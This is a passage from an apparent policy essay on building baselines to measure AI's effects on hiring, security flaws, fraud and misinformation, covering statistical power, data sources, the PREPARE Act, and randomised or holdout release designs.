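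That assumes the months are independent. The gain is smaller if neighbouring months are correlated, and Burlig and colleagues have a second formula for that case. The table applies both formulas to an invented study with ten firms in each group, twelve months of data after the event, and monthly employment that typically differs from each firm's own average by 5 per cent. In the last column, neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.5, which fades as months get further apart.

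| Months recorded before the event | Standard error, independent months | Standard error, correlated months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 6 | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| 12 | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| 24 | 0.8% | 1.3% |

Going from one month to twelve cuts the standard error by a factor of 2.5 in the middle column and 1.6 in the last one.

Following the firms for longer can't make up for having only one month of "before" data. The 1/T_B term stays at 1 however large T_A becomes, so the standard error can never fall below 2.2 per cent. The only remedy is to add firms. Matching the precision of a twelve-month baseline would take 130 firms instead of 20 if months are independent, and about 50 if they are correlated. When the units are countries or large platforms, there are no extra units to add. Researchers also can't check for pre-trends with a single month of data.

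How often to measure depends on the outcome. McKenzie (2012), in *Beyond baseline and follow-up*, argues that one survey before and one after can suit stable, precisely measured outcomes, such as many in health and education. Noisy outcomes such as business profits need several measurements at short intervals to average out the noise. Hiring and security incidents are more like profits, so they need monthly figures. Trust in the news probably changes slowly enough for two surveys a year.

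### What to record

| Measurement | Unit | How often | Existing source | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who received which AI system and version, and when | Customer organisation, country or language | At every change | AI companies' sales and release records | Mostly private, with no common format |
| Use of AI, and plans to use it | Firm | Every quarter, in fixed wording | US and European business surveys | Missing years, changed questions, little on how heavily firms use it |
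| Hires, leavers and headcount by occupation and age | Employer | Monthly | Danish wage register; ADP; US state unemployment-insurance records | US public records lack occupation; ADP lacks small and new firms |
| Tasks and hours of training | Worker, by occupation | Yearly | Surveys of working time and job requirements; AI companies' usage data | The surveys ask little about AI; usage data omit work done without it |
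| Share of viewed posts that mislead | Platform, language and topic | Twice a year | Science Feedback's samples in four EU countries | Starts in 2025, few languages |
| Trust in the news and belief in specific false claims | The same people each time | Twice a year | Mostly one-off experiments | Few repeated panels |
| Text known to predate generative AI | Website and language | Preserve once, then add new samples | Common Crawl; newspaper archives | Rarely shows how many people read a page |
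| Dates when each software flaw was found, reported and patched | Flaw | At every change | Public catalogues; Anthropic's dashboard | Dates of discovery and quiet patches; changing count rules |
| Security incidents, with results of mock attacks | Organisation | Monthly | Firms' own logs | Share of attacks that go unnoticed |
| Fraud losses | Victim, bank and type of fraud | Monthly | Police and bank records | Unreported cases; whether a voice or video was fake |

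The first row matters most, because without dates of access nobody can tell "before" from "after" in the other rows. It is also among the cheapest to record. Braghieri and colleagues knew only the term in which each college in the survey got Facebook, so they had to leave out students who answered during that term, who may or may not have had access yet. With exact dates, they could have kept those students.

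The other rows record outcomes, not what respondents think caused them. A firm can report how many people it hired in March, but to say whether AI was the reason, it would have to know how many it would have hired without AI. Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, expects answers about AI's effects to get worse the longer a firm has used it, because the firm will have changed so much else as well. Similarly, a police force should log every fraud on the same form, including those with no sign of AI. If it starts a separate file for AI fraud, a shift from ordinary to AI-assisted fraud will look like new crime.

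Any series that relies on a detector of AI-written text also needs a fixed set of texts for re-testing it.

### Who holds what

AI companies hold the exposure data, including which organisations bought which product, when, and roughly what people do with it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published analyses that sort conversations into types of work. According to Goldschlag, Anthropic's first index found people using AI for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36 per cent of occupations. But each company has data only on its own product, and none on people who don't use AI. Each also sorts conversations by its own method, and probably can't tell which industry a customer belongs to, because official industry codes apply to individual workplaces while a contract usually covers a whole firm.

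Statistical agencies collect data on outcomes, and their samples include firms that don't use AI. In the United States, these data are split among surveys that each have gaps. The Annual Business Survey reaches between 300,000 and 850,000 businesses, but it includes questions on AI only in some years, and its results are about two years old when published. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey reports every two weeks, but only 10 to 15 per cent of firms respond, and the Census Bureau withholds about 28 per cent of its state-level figures to protect confidentiality. The Current Population Survey has no questions on AI and is too small to track groups as narrow as programmers aged 22 to 25.

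Payroll processors and job-advert firms have large datasets that are updated quickly, but their customers aren't typical of all businesses, and a company can stop publishing its data when doing so is no longer profitable. Basic figures also differ between sources. Goldschlag's estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 run from 9 to 78 per cent, largely because each source defines use differently, so a study that took its baseline from one source and its follow-up from another could find almost any effect.

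Platforms know how many people saw each post, which researchers must otherwise estimate. Researchers have fact-checked samples, archives and survey panels, but these often depend on temporary grants.

No one party has both the exposure data and the outcome data, so someone has to join them. In the Facebook study, Braghieri and colleagues gave their list of dates to the American College Health Association, which runs the survey. The association matched the dates to its own records and added a column with the term in which each college got access. It then deleted anything that could identify a college and returned the file, so the researchers never learned which college was which. A statistical agency could do the same with a list of firms that bought an AI system. Goldschlag points out that the Census Bureau already matches firms to its records by name when it studies patents.

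### Proposals and where they stand

In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Jess Whittlestone and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that legislation can't keep up with AI, so governments need a standing capacity to measure what the systems can do and how they affect society. Much of the work since then has been about jobs.

Goldschlag's June 2026 report from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, makes eleven recommendations for American statistics. Together, two of them would come close to producing the dataset that could settle the dispute over young workers. One would add occupation to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which the Census Bureau builds from millions of unemployment-insurance records. The other would link the firms in that data to their answers about AI. Washington state already makes employers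 report occupation codes, and elsewhere the codes could come from the job titles on tax returns. A third recommendation would bring in a federal directory of new hires, which receives data sooner. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators appear about nine months late, whereas employers must report each hire to their state within 20 days, and the states pass the records to the directory at least twice a month.

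Other recommendations are weaker for this purpose. One is to have the monthly survey of job openings ask firms how many hires and layoffs were due to AI, though Goldschlag accepts that the answers will be useful only for a while. Asking whether the firm uses AI would be simpler and more valuable, because researchers could then compare hiring at users and non-users each month.

There is wide agreement that the existing survey questions should continue. A working session of the American Economic Association prioritized continuing to collect representative data on AI use in large government surveys. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes an index of how intensively people use generative AI, combining official surveys with AI companies' usage data.

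The AI Workforce PREPARE Act is the most detailed bill. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 3 December 2025 with support from both parties, and LegiScan's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025) records its referral to committee. A Senate subcommittee discussed it on 29 July 2026, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). At that hearing Liya Palagashvili, of the Mercatus Center, also asked for links between business surveys and actual hiring and wages, and for occupations in wage records. The text in AGORA's *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025* (2025) has four parts that bear on baselines:

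- Five federal surveys would have to ask about AI, including the type, how often people use it and how heavily. The deadline is a year after the law passes.
- The Labor Department would set up a scheme through which AI developers and users could volunteer anonymised data on use at work.
- The Census Bureau would publish flows of workers between at least 15 occupations, starting within 18 months, unless it judged this impracticable.
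- Employers giving notice of a mass layoff would have to say whether AI was a substantial factor, and estimate its share of the job losses.

The last part would miss most of what the employment studies found. In both the ADP data and the Danish registers, employment fell because firms hired fewer people, and employers don't have to file notices about jobs they never advertise. The survey questions would be more useful but late. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the first new questions could arrive as late as January 2028, and the data on flows between occupations could arrive as late as that summer. Every system released before then would become part of the baseline.

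Federal reporting by AI companies would be voluntary, so a company that expects bad news could stay out. A New York bill, the AI Labor Information Act, would instead require private employers to report how AI is affecting their workforce. In late August 2026, its supporters were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

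For misinformation, the strongest existing rule is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms and search engines to give approved researchers internal data for studying risks to society. The detailed procedure took effect in October 2025. Researchers apply through a national regulator, which sends the request to the platform. With this access, they could draw samples weighted by views without relying on keyword searches. But the right covers only data the platform still has, so a researcher who asks in 2028 can't get a 2026 baseline from posts the platform has already deleted.

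### Building the control group into the release

AI companies, unlike statistical agencies, can decide who gets a system first. Facebook spread its launch over two and a half years, partly because it had too few servers and partly to seem exclusive. AI companies also have limited capacity, and they release some models in stages for safety. Where customers have to wait anyway, the company could set the order by lottery.

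A company could sort applicant organisations by size and industry, draw lots within each group, and admit one batch a month. This would have suited Project Glasswing. If Anthropic had given the few most critical organisations immediate access and drawn lots among the rest, the early and late groups in the lottery would have differed only by chance. Anthropic could then have fairly compared the number of flaws each group found and patched, without lengthening the head start.

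A temporary holdout suits a release that doesn't have to be staged. The company gives the new system to nearly everyone and keeps a small random group on the old version for a fixed time. The holdout group can be small because the group with the new system is so large. In the example below, 1,000 organisations want the system, researchers have twelve months of data from before the release, and the holdout lasts three months. Each organisation's monthly outcome varies by 5 per cent, independently from month to month.

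| Organisations held back | Standard error | Smallest effect detectable at 80% power | Organisation-months of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.47% | 1.3% | 150 |
| 100 | 0.34% | 1.0% | 300 |
| 200 | 0.26% | 0.7% | 600 |
| 500 | 0.20% | 0.6% | 1,500 |

If a company with a thousand customers holds back 500 of them instead of 50, it delays ten times as many customers but makes the study only a little over twice as precise. It therefore has little reason to hold back more than a hundred.

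Small effects would be harder to detect in real data. If neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.5, the smallest detectable effect with 50 organisations rises from 1.3 to 1.7 per cent. If some of the organisations held back start using a rival product, the difference between the groups also shrinks, so the study has to record which ones do. A three-month holdout can show whether a new model makes support staff faster or lets more fraud through, but measuring effects on hiring would mean withholding the model for a year or more, which few customers would accept.

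The third measure is a public release log that records, for every change, the model version, the date, the countries, languages and types of customer that could use it, the safeguards in force, and any outage or withdrawal. Companies already announce big launches, but the log would also have to include the unannounced updates that change what customers are using halfway through a study. Companies could give the names of individual customers to a statistical agency confidentially. Facebook's front page happened to serve as such a log, and 675 of the 775 dates in the study depended on it.

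### Objections

Some baselines can't be recovered. Nobody can find out how much a given person trusted the news in 2021, or how long a programmer's task took before Copilot, unless somebody measured it then. But researchers can recover others from records that people made at the time for different reasons, as Braghieri and colleagues did with the dates. American tax returns ask for the taxpayer's occupation, and government researchers have turned many of the answers into occupation codes, so agencies could in principle reconstruct employment by occupation for years before ChatGPT. Old web pages and newspapers can provide baselines for text, if somebody keeps them.

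**Earlier AI systems have already affected the baseline.** A study that starts in December 2026 can therefore estimate only what the next system adds, but that is usually what decision-makers need to know. A harder problem arises once nearly every firm answers yes to "do you use AI?", because the question no longer separates an impact group from a control group. Researchers will then have to compare firms by which version they use and how intensively they use it. For example, they could compare a firm whose staff delegate whole projects to agents with one whose staff use a chatbot to tidy emails. Surveys should therefore start asking how much people use AI while some firms still answer "not at all".

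**Privacy.** Customer lists, conversations and wage records are all sensitive. The college health association's method keeps names away from researchers, but people in small groups can still be identifiable, which is why the Census Bureau withholds so many of its state-level figures. Protecting privacy therefore means losing detail, most of all for the rarest occupations and smallest states. Companies also fear that regulators will use the data they hand over. The PREPARE Act restricts volunteered data to statistical purposes and bars its use in antitrust cases or regulatory enforcement. These limits might persuade more companies to take part, but a regulator who learned of harm from the statistics would have to gather the evidence again.

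The PREPARE Act authorises $22 million up to 2030 for its consultations, technical hires, benchmark prizes and data-sharing scheme, while Anthropic promised up to $100 million in model credits for Glasswing alone. The bill gives the agencies no new money for the survey questions. Survey space is also limited, so a new question may displace an old one. Fact-checking is expensive, since a reliable study of one platform could require checking 60,000 posts. If money is short, release logs and unchanged survey wording should come first because they cost almost nothing. Platforms can also store random samples of posts now and pay fact-checkers later if a question arises.

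Holding a system back from people it would help harms them. In the example with 50 organisations, the delay adds up to 150 organisation-months without the new version. If the system is harmful, the delay protects the holdout group, and everyone else learns of the harm sooner from the comparison. Before the release, the company usually doesn't know whether the system will help or harm. That uncertainty is the ethical case for random assignment, as it is in medicine. The company should tell customers that a holdout exists, and set a rule in advance for ending it early if the difference is large. Where it already knows that a release will help, as with a fix for a security flaw, it should release to everyone at once, without a control group.
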